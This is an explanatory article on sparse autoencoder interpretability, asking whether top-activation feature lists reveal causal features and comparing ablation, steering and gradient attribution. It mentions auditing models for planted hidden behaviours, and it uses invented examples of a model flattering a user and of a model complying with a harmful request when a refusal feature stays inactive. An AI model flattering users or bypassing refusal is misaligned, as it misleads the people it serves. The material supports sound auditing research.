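# Does ranking features by activation strength find the ones that cause a model's behaviour?

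## What is a top-activation list, and what makes a feature causal?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these entries features or, in many papers, latents. A feature is often easier to interpret than one of the model's neurons because it tends to respond to something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, an error in code, or a wish to be alone.

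This makes SAEs attractive to auditors, the people or AI agents who investigate a model for hidden or unintended behaviour. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), the company's interpretability researchers say they usually find a transcript in which the model does something concerning, identify the important active features in it, and then use those features, for instance to monitor other transcripts. A common way to choose the features is to take those that fired most strongly, which gives a top-activation list. This list records which features were active while the model behaved badly. To ask whether they also caused the behaviour, we need to know what the numbers in the list are.

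### How an SAE takes a model's state apart

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every token, each layer of the model passes on a long vector of numbers, the internal state $x$, which later layers use to compute the next token. Many researchers suspect that a model represents more concepts in $x$ than $x$ has dimensions, by giving each concept a direction almost at right angles to the others. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to recover those directions.

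It does so in two steps. The encoder computes one number for each feature $i$:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is a vector and $b_i$ a constant, both learned in training, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. (Some newer SAEs use a different cut-off.) The number $f_i(x)$ is the feature's activation. It is zero unless the state lies far enough along $w_i$. The decoder then rebuilds the state from these activations:

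$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The vector $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction, which is what the feature adds to the state when it fires.

Training adjusts all these vectors to reduce the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ plus a penalty on the activations, $\lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i \rVert$. The penalty drives most activations to zero. Neither term involves the model's output, so training rewards an SAE for describing the state accurately with few active features, regardless of how later layers use that state.

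The penalty includes the length $\lVert d_i \rVert$ because an SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction, which would leave the rebuilt state unchanged. A raw activation therefore means little without the length of the direction it multiplies. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) multiply the raw activation by this length and call the product the activation. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) give every decoder direction a length of one. Under either convention, the activation is the size of the feature's contribution to the state, so a list ordered by activation is ordered by that size.

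Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The rebuilt states accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the real ones, so up to 35% was missing. No list of features can contain this missing part, but the model still uses it, so Marks and colleagues keep it as an explicit error term.

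Features also differ greatly in how often they fire. A feature's density is the share of tokens in a large corpus on which its activation is above zero. A feature for commas would have a high density, while a feature for one basketball player would have a very low one. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained were dead, meaning that they did not fire once on a sample of ten million tokens.

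### How features get their labels

Training produces vectors without names, so researchers usually name a feature by collecting texts on which it fires and looking for what they have in common. In two examples from *DECODE* (2026), a study of how automated labelling goes wrong, mathematics is a sensible guess for a feature that fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and a feature that fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" probably tracks typing errors. Templeton and colleagues illustrate their features with passages from the 20 texts that activate each one most.

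Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so a language model writes most labels. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, show the labelling model ten random phrases that activate the feature and ten that do not. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) found that the strongest-activating examples are often near-copies of one another, which biases the label toward their literal wording. It therefore adds randomly sampled contexts and a list of the tokens that the decoder direction makes more or less likely, and it lets the labelling model call a feature uninterpretable.

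That list of tokens is a different kind of evidence from the activating texts. The encoder vector $w_i$ determines where a feature fires, and the decoder direction $d_i$ determines what it adds. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) separates the two using only the model's weights. Multiplying the encoder vector by the model's token embeddings shows which input tokens the feature responds to. Multiplying the decoder direction by the matrix that turns the final state into a score for each possible next token shows which tokens' scores the feature raises. Most labels rest mainly on activating texts, so an auditor who sees a feature labelled "mathematics" on a list learns where it tends to fire, but has to find out separately how it affects the model's answer.

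### How people build the list

The simplest list covers a single token. One runs the prompt through the model, sorts the features by activation at that token and keeps the top $k$. For the token "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", Templeton and colleagues got, in order:

- the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge itself
- a feature for the word "bridge" in several languages
- one for words in phrases that involve "Golden Gate"
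- one for "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges
- one for the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu

All five plainly have to do with the prompt. The list contains nothing about what the model would write next.

Each token has its own list, so longer texts need more work. With 200 active features per token, a 500-token reply yields 100,000 activations. Some auditing tools keep the lists separate and shorten them. In *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of models with planted behaviours, the tool takes the top 50 features at each token, and a language model then discards syntactic and incoherent entries. Other methods pool over tokens, so that every feature gets one score for the whole text. Jiang and colleagues take the maximum. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) takes the average over chosen tokens and multiplies it by $\log(1/\text{density})$, which lowers the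 scores of features that fire on almost everything.

Ranking features by their maximum activation can produce a different order from ranking them by their average. Suppose that in a reply of 100 tokens, one feature fires once, with an activation of 20, and another fires on every token, with an activation of 2. The first feature ranks higher by maximum, at 20 to 2, but lower by average, at 0.2 to 2.

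A newer variant averages at an earlier stage. In work that Anthropic reported in June 2026, Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson averaged a model's internal state over a whole turn of conversation and trained an SAE on the averages, which gives one short list of features per turn. In one example, a model had said that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The top features of an ordinary SAE concerned digits and arithmetic, while the top feature of the turn-averaged SAE concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model judge preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time, but the ordinary features were better for telling one turn from nine others (95% against 74%). Both comparisons measure how well a list describes a text, and a list could do very well on them even if none of its features affected the reply.

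Other lists compare two conditions. Templeton and colleagues often found that features for syntax, punctuation and specific words topped the list for a single prompt, so they looked for features that were active on every prompt in one set and inactive on a contrasting set. Jiang and colleagues measure the share of documents in which each feature fires in each of two collections, then rank features by the difference. Another method keeps the texts fixed and compares the model before and after further training, ranking features by the change in their average activation, called the activation difference.

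All of these lists, from the single token to the comparison, can be computed from a recording of the model's activity, without intervening on the model. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) calls such scores observational. It notes that "discovery is observational, yet use is interventional", because people then use the chosen features for interventions.

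### How to measure an effect

According to *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), the accepted standard for a causal claim in this field is to intervene on the feature and measure what changes in the model. This requires first choosing what to measure. For the prompt "The teacher", Marks and colleagues use the log-probability of "are" minus the log-probability of "is". Let $m$ be any such score, as a function of the internal state $x$.

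**Ablation** removes a feature. The researcher sets its activation to zero, leaves the rest of the state alone (including the SAE's error term), runs the remaining layers and records the change:

$$m(x - f_i(x)\,d_i) - m(x)$$

If the score drops when a feature's activation is set to zero, the feature was contributing to it. Some researchers instead set the activation to its average over many texts, which removes only what is unusual about the current text. Ablation takes a separate run of the model for every feature, which is slow when a long text has many thousands of activations. Zero-ablation also has no effect on a feature whose activation is already zero.

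In **steering**, the researcher adds a feature by replacing $x$ with $x + c\,d_i$, for a chosen amount $c$, and sees what the model writes. Because this works just as well for a feature that was inactive, steering is a good test of what a feature can do but a weaker test of what it did in a given reply.

The **gradient** $g$ is the vector of slopes of the score $m$ with respect to each number in $x$. The dot product $g \cdot d_i$ is the rate at which the score rises as the state moves a small way along the feature's decoder direction. One backward pass, the same computation that developers use to train models, gives $g$, and each feature then requires one dot product.

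**Attribution** combines the slope with the activation:

$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i(x)\,(g \cdot d_i)$$

This estimates how much of the score would disappear if one ablated the feature to zero. If the baseline is the average instead, one multiplies the slope by the distance from the average. The estimate is exact if the slope is constant between the feature's present activation and zero, and gets worse the more the slope varies. When that is a problem, Marks and colleagues average the slope over ten points along the way, which takes more computation. A feature can also have a negative attribution, which means that it was lowering the score.

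These definitions separate three questions: whether a feature was active, whether it could change the output, and whether it contributed to this output. Measuring activation settles only the first. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) write that a gradient finds the features that "could maximally cause" a given reply, while attribution finds those that "did maximally cause" it. A feature needs both influence and activity to get a high attribution score.

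To say that a feature contributed to a behaviour is a fairly modest claim. Guo and colleagues define attribution as the first-order effect of one specified intervention. They treat it as a broader question whether a feature is necessary for a behaviour, sufficient for it, or the only mechanism behind it.

### Three features in three orders

An invented example shows how far the answers can diverge. Suppose a model has flattered a user, and an auditor wants to know why. The score $m$ is the log-probability of the flattering reply minus that of a neutral one. Three features, A, B and C, have decoder directions of length one, and at the token in question they have these values:

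| Feature | Activation | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| B | 3 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The features rank A, B, C by activation. Feature A adds four times as much to the state as B, but the later layers hardly respond to its direction. If the slopes stay constant, ablating A lowers the score by 0.12, which reduces the flattering reply's probability advantage over the neutral one by about a tenth.

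The order by attribution is B, A, C. Ablating B lowers the score by 1.2, which divides the ratio between the two probabilities by about 3.3.

Ranking the features by gradient gives the order C, B, A. Feature C was inactive, so it contributed nothing to this reply and ablating it changes nothing. But steering the model by one unit along C would raise the score by about 2, more than B contributed with an activation of 3.

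An auditor who ranks the features by activation will start with A, and may blame the flattery on a feature whose removal would barely change the reply. If the same auditor ranked them by gradient, they would start with C, which would work well for making the model flatter people in future but did not contribute to the flattery in this reply.

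## Why can a strongly active feature have little effect?

Feature A in the invented example topped the activation list but contributed almost nothing because its gradient was small. We call this gradient, $g \cdot d_i$, the feature's sensitivity, $s_i$. Attribution estimates a feature's effect as $f_i \times s_i$, while a top-activation list orders features by $f_i$ alone.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), a paper from OpenAI, describes sorting the features of a GPT-2 SAE by activation times gradient. This quickly turned up a profanity feature, and setting it to negative values made the model's text much less profane. In *Beyond Input Activations* (2025), Shu, Wu and colleagues approximate how much a model's output changes when a feature is set to zero. They derive the same product, activation times gradient, and conclude that activation alone is not an effective estimate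 of influence.

### When the two orders agree

Suppose feature A is more active than feature B. A has the larger effect only if its higher activation outweighs any lower sensitivity of the score to it, i.e. if $f_A/f_B > |s_B|/|s_A|$. In the flattery example, A was 4 times as active as B, but the score was 40 times as sensitive to B, so B had the larger effect.

For a whole list it helps to take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

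$$\log|\text{effect}_i| \approx \log f_i + \log|s_i|$$

If every active feature had the same sensitivity, the two rankings would be identical. If sensitivities vary independently of activations, the correlation between log activation and log effect is $\sigma_f/\sqrt{\sigma_f^2+\sigma_s^2}$, where $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_s$ are the standard deviations of log activation and log sensitivity. The correlation is about 0.95 when log activation varies three times as much as log sensitivity, 0.71 when they vary equally, and 0.32 when log sensitivity varies three times as much. Activation is therefore a good guide to effect only if sensitivities are fairly uniform. SAE training gives no reason to expect this, since it never involves the model's output.

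A feature has one activation at a given token, but its effect also depends on how sensitive the output is to it, and that sensitivity varies with the question being asked. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", an auditor could ask why the model gives "Paris" a higher probability than "Lyon", or why it gives "Paris" a higher probability than "a". A feature for French geography might matter a great deal to the first comparison and little to the second. Ranking features by activation gives the same list for both questions, so it cannot match the order of effects in both. The list also omits the sign of each effect, so a feature near the top may have been suppressing the behaviour.

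Guo and colleagues give an example in which Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". An observational method, which scores importance using only recorded activations and outputs, ranked one feature first and another 23rd out of 39. Ablating the top-ranked feature moved the state by a distance of 97 but raised the probability of "Turkish" only from 0.349 to 0.353. Ablating the 23rd moved the state by 24 and raised the probability to 0.403. Per unit of distance, the lower-ranked feature had more than 50 times the effect. On "Most people in Lebanon speak", the two ablations moved the state by similar distances (19 and 15), but ablating the lower-ranked feature changed the log-probability of "Arabic" about 150 times as much. They picked this case after seeing their overall results, by a rule that required attribution to do better than the observational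 method, so it illustrates how sensitivities can differ but isn't evidence of how often they do.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* selects features that recur when a model learns tasks from examples in its prompt. It ablates these features together and compares the damage with that from ablating random sets of the same size whose features fire about as often and as strongly. Ablating the selected features lowered accuracy in all 12 combinations of task and SAE design, by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points, and did specific damage beyond that from the matched sets. Sets of features that are about equally active can therefore have quite different effects.

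### What activation does settle

The best argument for looking at activations first is that zero-ablating a feature at a token where it is inactive changes nothing, however sensitive the output is to that feature. In the SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, keeping only the active features rules out more than 99.9% of the dictionary at an average token.

Shu and colleagues' experiments suggest that one can also discard features that barely fire. They took questions about short passages that Gemma 2 9B Instruct had answered correctly, and ranked the active features by their average activation over the text. They then zeroed the lowest-ranked features, up to half as many as were active on the last token. The model still gave exactly the right answer 98.4% of the time. Many more features fire somewhere in a passage than on its last token, so the zeroed features had probably fired rarely or weakly.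 The result supports discarding the lowest-ranked features, but provides little evidence about how to order the highest-ranked ones.

An auditor who looks only at active features will miss behaviour caused by a feature failing to fire. For example, a model might comply with a harmful request because a refusal feature stayed inactive. Zero-ablation cannot detect this because the feature's activation is already zero, but setting it to its average might restore the refusal.

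Excluding inactive features is such an effective filter that it can make a ranking look better than it is. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) calls this the activity confound. SHAP divides a model's output among its inputs, and the study compares SHAP rankings made for individual sentences with one fixed ranking for all sentences. The top features in the fixed ranking are usually inactive in any single sentence, so a sentence-specific ranking can score better simply by listing active features. To control for this, the study repeats the comparison among active features only. Top-activation lists need a similar control, because beating a random draw from the whole dictionary shows that the filter works, while testing the ranking requires comparing active features with one another.

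### Identical records, different effects

An auditor with many recordings of activations can also make calculations from them, such as ranking features by how strongly their activation correlates with the behaviour. Guo and colleagues proved that, in general, no calculation of this kind determines what an intervention would do.

They group prompts that share a task, an answer and a length. Let $H$ be the model's state at every position after the first, strung together into one long vector, and let $F(H)$ be the output of interest, here the log-probability of the answer. An intervention replaces $H$ with $H + \Delta(H)$. At each position it changes, the edit is $c\,d_i$ for steering and $-f_i\,d_i$ for zero-ablation. The quantity they want is the average first-order effect of the edit:

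$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\right]$$

This is the attribution from the earlier formula, averaged over prompts and extended to any edit. It has the opposite sign for ablation, because $\alpha$ is the change from removing the feature.

Now take all the differences between observed states, and let $V$ be the set of directions that one can build by combining them. Natural prompts show how the output varies along $V$ and nowhere else. Proposition 1 exploits this. Choose a vector $\zeta$ at right angles to everything in $V$, fix one observed state $x_1$, and define a second response function:

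$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta^\top (x - x_1)$$

For any observed state $x$, the difference $x - x_1$ lies in $V$, so the added term is zero. The two functions therefore give the same output on every observed prompt, and any statistic computed from the records is the same for both. But the effect of an edit with average $\bar u$ differs between them by $\bar u^\top \zeta$. If $\bar u$ has any component outside $V$, scaling $\zeta$ can make the effect any real number.

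For example, suppose two prompts have states $(1, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$ and outputs 1 and 3. These records fit $F(x) = x_1$, $F(x) = x_1 + 5x_2$ and $F(x) = x_1 - 5x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ now mean the first and second coordinates. Adding one unit to the second coordinate changes the output by 0, 5 or −5 depending on which function is right, and we can't tell which from these records because the second coordinate was 0 in both.

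The proof requires some technical conditions: the output must change smoothly with the state and not grow too fast, and the slopes and edits must have finite average squares. The intervention must add to the state and keep the SAE's error term. The recorded target must be the model's own output, up to rescaling and noise that averages to zero. The two conditions that matter most in practice concern which functions one is willing to consider and which directions the prompts cover.

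The set of candidate functions must include every function formed by adding a linear term to a candidate. A trained model is a single fixed function, and $F_\zeta$ may resemble nothing that training would produce. An auditor who had grounds for ruling out the alternatives could infer more from the records, but those grounds would have to come from outside the records. A general belief that models respond smoothly is not enough. Adding a linear term leaves the curvature of $F$ unchanged, so even a strict bound on how fast the slopes vary does not exclude the resulting function.

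The average edit must also lie outside $V$. With $n$ prompts, $V$ has at most $n - 1$ dimensions, while GPT-2's state at each token has 768. An auditor with only one transcript has no differences between states to use, so $V$ contains only the zero vector and every nonzero edit lies outside it. Guo and colleagues' test groups had at most eleven prompts each, and almost all of a typical steering edit fell outside the directions they spanned.

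More data can help if the states follow a distribution with a density, meaning that they spread out in every direction. Then $V$ is the whole space and Proposition 1 no longer applies. Enough recordings would in principle determine $F$ over the observed region, and so its slopes. The paper's Theorem 1 addresses the separate question of whether a simple ranking would extract those slopes.

### Where a probe's prediction goes wrong

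A ranking by correlation does not predict how much the output will change under an edit, so Guo and colleagues turn to a close relative that does. A linear probe is a regression that predicts the output from some summary of the state, such as how far the state at the last token lies along a feature's decoder direction. If the fitted coefficient is 0.5 and an edit raises that number by 2, the probe predicts a change of 1. They call this prediction the probe-implied change, $\rho(\Delta)$. Theorem 1 splits its error into three parts:

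$$\rho - \alpha = \text{Stein residual} + \text{omitted-variable term} - \text{edit-gradient covariance}$$

The equation is exact for any distribution of states with finite variances, as long as the probe's input varies and the average squared slopes and edits are finite.

The Stein residual arises when a slope fitted across prompts differs from the average of the model's slopes at the individual prompts. Suppose the state is a single number, equally often −1 and 1, and $F(x) = x^3$. A line through the two observed points has slope 1, so the probe predicts a change of 1 for an edit of +1. The derivative $3x^2$ is 3 at both points, so $\alpha = 3$ and the residual is 1 − 3 = −2. With an SAE, the log-probability of an answer might climb steeply as a feature's activation rises from 0 to 2, then level off. Prompts with activations of 0 and 10 would give the probe a clear positive slope, although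 small changes at 10 have almost no effect. The residual is zero if the response is linear, or if the states follow a normal distribution that varies in every direction. Sparse features are zero most of the time, so their distribution is far from normal.

The omitted-variable term is closest to the problem of features that are merely active alongside a behaviour. Let the state have two coordinates that are always equal, $H = (X, X)$, and let the output depend only on the second, $F(x) = x_2$. Fit a probe on the first coordinate. Its coefficient is

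$$\beta = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(X, X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)} = 1$$

so the probe predicts that adding 1 to the first coordinate will raise the output by 1. The edit turns $(X, X)$ into $(X + 1, X)$, and the output stays at $X$. The true effect is 0. In the recorded data, a rise of 1 in the first coordinate always came with a rise of 1 in the second, and the probe gives the first coordinate credit for both. The edit moves one coordinate and leaves the other where it was.

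If the two coordinates are the activations of two features, neither a ranking by activation nor a correlation with the output can distinguish the features, because their activations are the same on every prompt. Yet ablating one does nothing, while ablating the other takes the output to zero. Real features are rarely such perfect copies, but SAEs often split a concept among several features that tend to fire together. The same problem can arise across token positions, when a probe uses the last token and the intervention edits an earlier token whose state varies with the last token's state.

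The edit-gradient covariance is nonzero when the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity vary together across prompts. It is zero for steering, which adds the same amount everywhere, but usually not for ablation, which removes more where the feature was more active. For example, if a state is 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the other half, and $F(x) = x^2/4$, then ablating the state to zero makes an edit of 0 where the slope is 0 and an edit of −2 where the slope is 1. The average of edit times slope is −1, but the average edit times the average slope is −1 × 0.5, or −0.5. The probe predicts −0.5, so it misses half of the attribution.

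In this case, the probe's estimate is correct for the full ablation. Removing the state lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half the prompts, an average change of −0.5. The attribution overstates this effect because the slope shrinks as the state is removed. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) analyses this error in detail. Theorem 1 compares the probe with the first-order effect, which can differ from the effect of a large edit.

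### Ablating features that fire rarely or early

Corollary 1 in Guo and colleagues applies the theorem to zero-ablation and splits the attribution of feature $j$ into two terms, $\alpha = M_j + C_j$. $M_j$ is the negative sum, over positions, of the feature's average activation times the model's average sensitivity. $C_j$ is the negative sum, over positions, of the covariance between activation and sensitivity.

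It might seem that $C_j$ is a small correction. For an ablation at a single position, however, the ratio of the two is

$$\frac{|C_j|}{|M_j|} = |\text{correlation}| \times \mathrm{CV}(\text{activation}) \times \mathrm{CV}(\text{sensitivity})$$

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation divided by the size of the mean. A feature that fires with constant strength on 1% of prompts has a CV of about 10. If the sensitivity has a CV of 1 and its correlation with the activation is 0.3, then $C_j$ is three times as large as $M_j$. It can also have the opposite sign, in which case the two averages would point to the wrong direction of effect. Knowing a feature's average activation and the model's average sensitivity to it is therefore not enough when the feature is rare. One has to multiply activation by sensitivity on each prompt, and then average.

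The corollary also covers features that act early in a text. If a probe uses only the final position and a feature never fires there, the probe predicts that ablating the feature will change nothing, whatever its real attribution. On three of the four models, roughly a third of the features tested had a negligible predicted effect but a non-negligible attribution, nearly always for this reason. A list of the top activations at the last token can miss the same features. In questions like the Kobe Bryant one, where a name early in the prompt determines the answer, a feature could fire on the name and pass information forward through later layers, yet be absent from the list at the token where the model answers. Pooling over all tokens would include such a feature but still rank it only by activation.

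### Which rankings this covers, and what gradients add

Proposition 1 covers every observational score, including correlations, differences in average activation between classes of prompts, rank tests (which compare the order of activations in two groups) and probe weights. Theorem 1 is narrower because it needs a predicted change. It still covers correlations between one feature's activation and the output, and differences between class averages when the target has two values, because rescaling turns both into probe coefficients. Rank tests don't predict the size of a change, so only Proposition 1 applies to them.

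A top-activation list uses less information than any of these because it doesn't depend on the model's output. Two models could have identical activations but completely different outputs, and their lists would be the same. The proposition therefore also applies to these lists, including those that take an average or a maximum over many texts.

Unlike the records, gradients include the slopes along directions in which natural prompts never vary. In the case with states $(1, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$, the gradient would give the slope along the second coordinate, which would distinguish the three candidate functions. Averaging the product of edit and slope over prompts then gives $\alpha$ for those prompts, and the same gradients can be used to estimate each part of the probe's error. In Guo and colleagues' tests, the result closely matched the measured effect of small steering edits. To compute gradients,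 though, an auditor needs access to the model's weights and has to choose which output to explain. Someone who has only a log of active features can't calculate $\alpha$ or estimate the probe's error, and has to treat the list as a set of candidates.

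## What happens when high-ranked features are tested?

High-ranked features may still have larger effects than those further down the list, and researchers can check this by ablating or steering them. However, most experiments so far use a slightly different ranking. Many rank features by covariation, which is how closely a feature's activation tracks a behaviour across many texts, rather than by raw activation. A feature that fires strongly on every text would rank near the top by raw activation but near the bottom by covariation.

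### Removing the most active features

Shu and colleagues ran the most direct test of raw activation in a language model. They asked the model questions about short passages and zeroed the highest-ranked features as well as the lowest-ranked ones. They ranked features by average activation over the text and, separately, by the average of activation times gradient, with the gradient taken from the model's score for its own answer. The model had answered every question correctly beforehand. The table shows the share of questions it still answered exactly right after they zeroed the top features at every token.

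| Number of features zeroed | Ranked by activation | Ranked by activation times gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% | 80.5% |
| 10 | 91.8% | 51.2% |
| 20 | 85.5% | 39.5% |
| 30 | 75.4% | 37.8% |
| Half as many as were active on the last token | 53.4% | 30.6% |

Zeroing ten features chosen by attribution did slightly more damage than zeroing the largest set chosen by activation. On about 92% of the questions, the model still answered correctly without its ten most active features, although those features may have made the correct answer more likely.

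Activation did carry some information. Zeroing the largest set of features from the top of the activation ranking lowered the model's score by 47 percentage points, while zeroing a set of the same size from the bottom lowered it by less than 2. But the features at the bottom hardly fire, so the activity confound may explain much of this gap.

Exact match is also a crude measure, because any change in wording makes an answer count as wrong. If the model needs a feature to write any text, zeroing it will spoil the answer even if the feature is unrelated to the question.

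In a second experiment, the same researchers tested more directly whether the features affect the content of the answer. They removed the top features for one question, inserted the top features from another question about the same passage, and checked whether the model now answered that other question. With ten features, it did so 4.6% of the time when they chose features by activation and 8.0% when they chose by attribution. With one feature, the two methods were nearly equal (4.2% and 4.6%), and with the largest sets the rates fell to 0.2% and 3.4%. Features from the bottom of either list never had this effect. Attribution again worked better, but even the features with the highest attribution seldom carried enough information to make the model answer the other question.

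Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, rank features by raw activation in models that control robots. They compare four ways of choosing features:

- the highest average activation over the whole task
- the highest average activation around recurring events, such as the gripper closing
- the clearest spike or change of level at those events, after subtracting the average
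- a random choice among features that fire at some point

They then scale the chosen features up or down while the robot attempts its task. Scaling a feature moves the model's internal state in proportion to the feature's activation, so this test favours strongly active features. Even so, in the OpenVLA model, the features that changed at the events had the strongest effects.

The results were less clear on a second model, π0.5. Changing single features had little effect on the part that processes images and language, but changing the features chosen by nearly any of the score-based rankings made the part that generates movements fail. Features with high average activation may therefore matter a great deal in the movement part, but with so many rankings causing failure, we can't tell which is best.

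### Predicting what an edit will do

Guo and colleagues tested covariation rather than raw activation. They used four language models (GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B), each with an SAE at one layer, and eleven tasks ranging from naming a country's capital to two-digit subtraction. They selected features on 7,063 prompts and kept another 1,755 for testing. Their main statistic for finding features, FDFI, estimates how important each feature is for predicting the model's output, accounting for features' tendency to be active together.

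In one test, researchers ablated the selected features one at a time and measured the change in the log-probability of the right answer. They then checked whether a gradient and a linear probe had predicted the direction of the change.

| Model | Gradient predicted the right direction | Probe predicted the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% |
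| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% |

This probe did much worse than a coin toss, which would be right half the time, because it uses only the last token. It therefore predicts no change for features that fire only on earlier tokens, and Guo and colleagues count that as a wrong answer.

They therefore also fitted probes to averages over all the tokens in the prompt. These probes missed the edit entirely for 2% of features or less, down from between 9% and 53%, depending on the model. But their predictions still had the opposite sign to the attribution for about 16% of features on Llama-3.1-8B and for 34% to 54% on the other three models.

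Gradients also predicted the size of the change better than the probe did. For gradients, the correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.94 on GPT-2 and 0.97 on Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.60 and 0.57 on the two Gemma models. For the probe, it ranged from −0.05 to 0.42.

The researchers also steered the models along the ten features per task with the largest probe weights. The median weight was about 130 to 400 times as large as the effect of steering. Attribution matched the direction of the effect for all 380 combinations of feature and task, and its median error in size was around 0.1% or less. This accuracy is expected, because attribution uses a gradient, which is nearly exact over small steps, and these steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than a tenth of a percent.

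Larger steps are a more useful test. When Guo and colleagues moved the state by as much as the feature's maximum activation, attribution was still closer to the measured effect than the probe weight in at least 97% of cases. But it was off by more than half its own value for 4% to 24% of the features, depending on the model and how they chose the features. At five times that distance, it was off by that much for 39% to 74% of them. Attribution therefore predicts the effects of edits well when they are the size a feature's own activity produces, but poorly when they are as large as the very strong steering used in some demonstrations.

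### Choosing the most effective features

An auditor usually wants to know which feature on a list to look at first. Guo and colleagues took 28 combinations of model and task in which FDFI had selected at least two features, and steered with each of these features by its maximum activation. They then checked which ranking had put the most effective feature first, meaning the one that changed the output most per unit of distance.

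Attribution found the most steerable feature in 16 of the 28 cases, FDFI in 3 and the size of the probe weight in 1. Choosing at random would find it in about 3.3 cases on average. The discovery statistic was therefore no better than chance at finding the most steerable feature among those it had selected.

Dividing by distance favours attribution here because, for steering by a fixed amount, attribution is the slope along the feature's direction and does not depend on the feature's activation. If we instead measure the total change, so that a high maximum activation counts in a feature's favour, attribution finds the best feature in 18 cases, FDFI in 5 and the probe weight (scaled in the same way) in 4. Attribution's advantage also depends on the size of the step. Measured per unit of distance, it was right in all 28 cases for small steps. For steps of five times the maximum activation,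 it was right in only 5, compared with 2 for FDFI and 3 for the probe weight.

Guo and colleagues designed this comparison after seeing their main results, and they computed attribution on the same prompts they used for steering. The comparison also included only candidates that FDFI had already chosen from a much larger pool, and a method can be good at finding candidates without being good at ordering them.

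Another experiment avoids most of these problems. For each task, the experiment used six methods to choose sets of up to ten active features. Each set was then ablated on prompts that had not been used to choose it. The table gives the average size of the effect on the answer's log-probability, in standard deviations for the task. A class difference is the difference in a feature's average activation between prompts where the right answer had a high probability and prompts where it had a low one.

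| Features chosen by | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.47 | 0.51 | 2.17 | 0.31 |
| FDFI | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| Class difference | 0.14 | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Correlation | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Rank test | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Probe weight | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

The sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank test or probe weight in every combination of model and task. Across all models, attribution also beat FDFI in 23 of 28 combinations, but on Gemma-2-2B the FDFI sets had the larger average effect, and the class-difference sets did about as well as attribution. The results vary a lot from task to task. When Guo and colleagues allow for this, the 95% interval for attribution's average advantage over FDFI runs from −0.18 to 1.44, so the experiment doesn't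 establish that attribution would beat FDFI on new tasks.

The measure also favours attribution, because the researchers chose the attribution sets to have the largest combined effect, which tends to select features that all push the answer in the same direction. A set chosen by correlation can mix features that raise the answer's probability with features that lower it, and their effects partly cancel when they are ablated together. So a set can have a small effect even when its individual features do affect the answer.

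The hand-picked example about the language spoken in Turkey comes from this group of experiments. Attribution did less well on another prompt from the same case, "Italy's most widely spoken language is". Gradients predicted that ablating either the attribution set or the FDFI set would raise the probability of "Italian", but it fell from 0.622 to 0.593 with the attribution set and to 0.562 with the FDFI set. The predictions for single features were close on this prompt, but removing ten features at once moved the state much further than removing one.

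### Detecting a word and producing it

Auditors also read the labels of the features in a ranked list, which are based mostly on the texts that activate each feature. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) examined whether these texts show what a feature does to the model's output. Their study tests labels rather than rankings by raw activation or covariation.

Each feature gets two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that its decoder direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are among those 20, so it is high if the feature fires on the same words that its direction promotes. The output score measures what happens when the feature is strongly amplified while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience,". It is based on how much the probability rises for whichever of the 20 tokens the model ranks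 highest, and the rise counts for more if that token ranks high among all the model's predictions.

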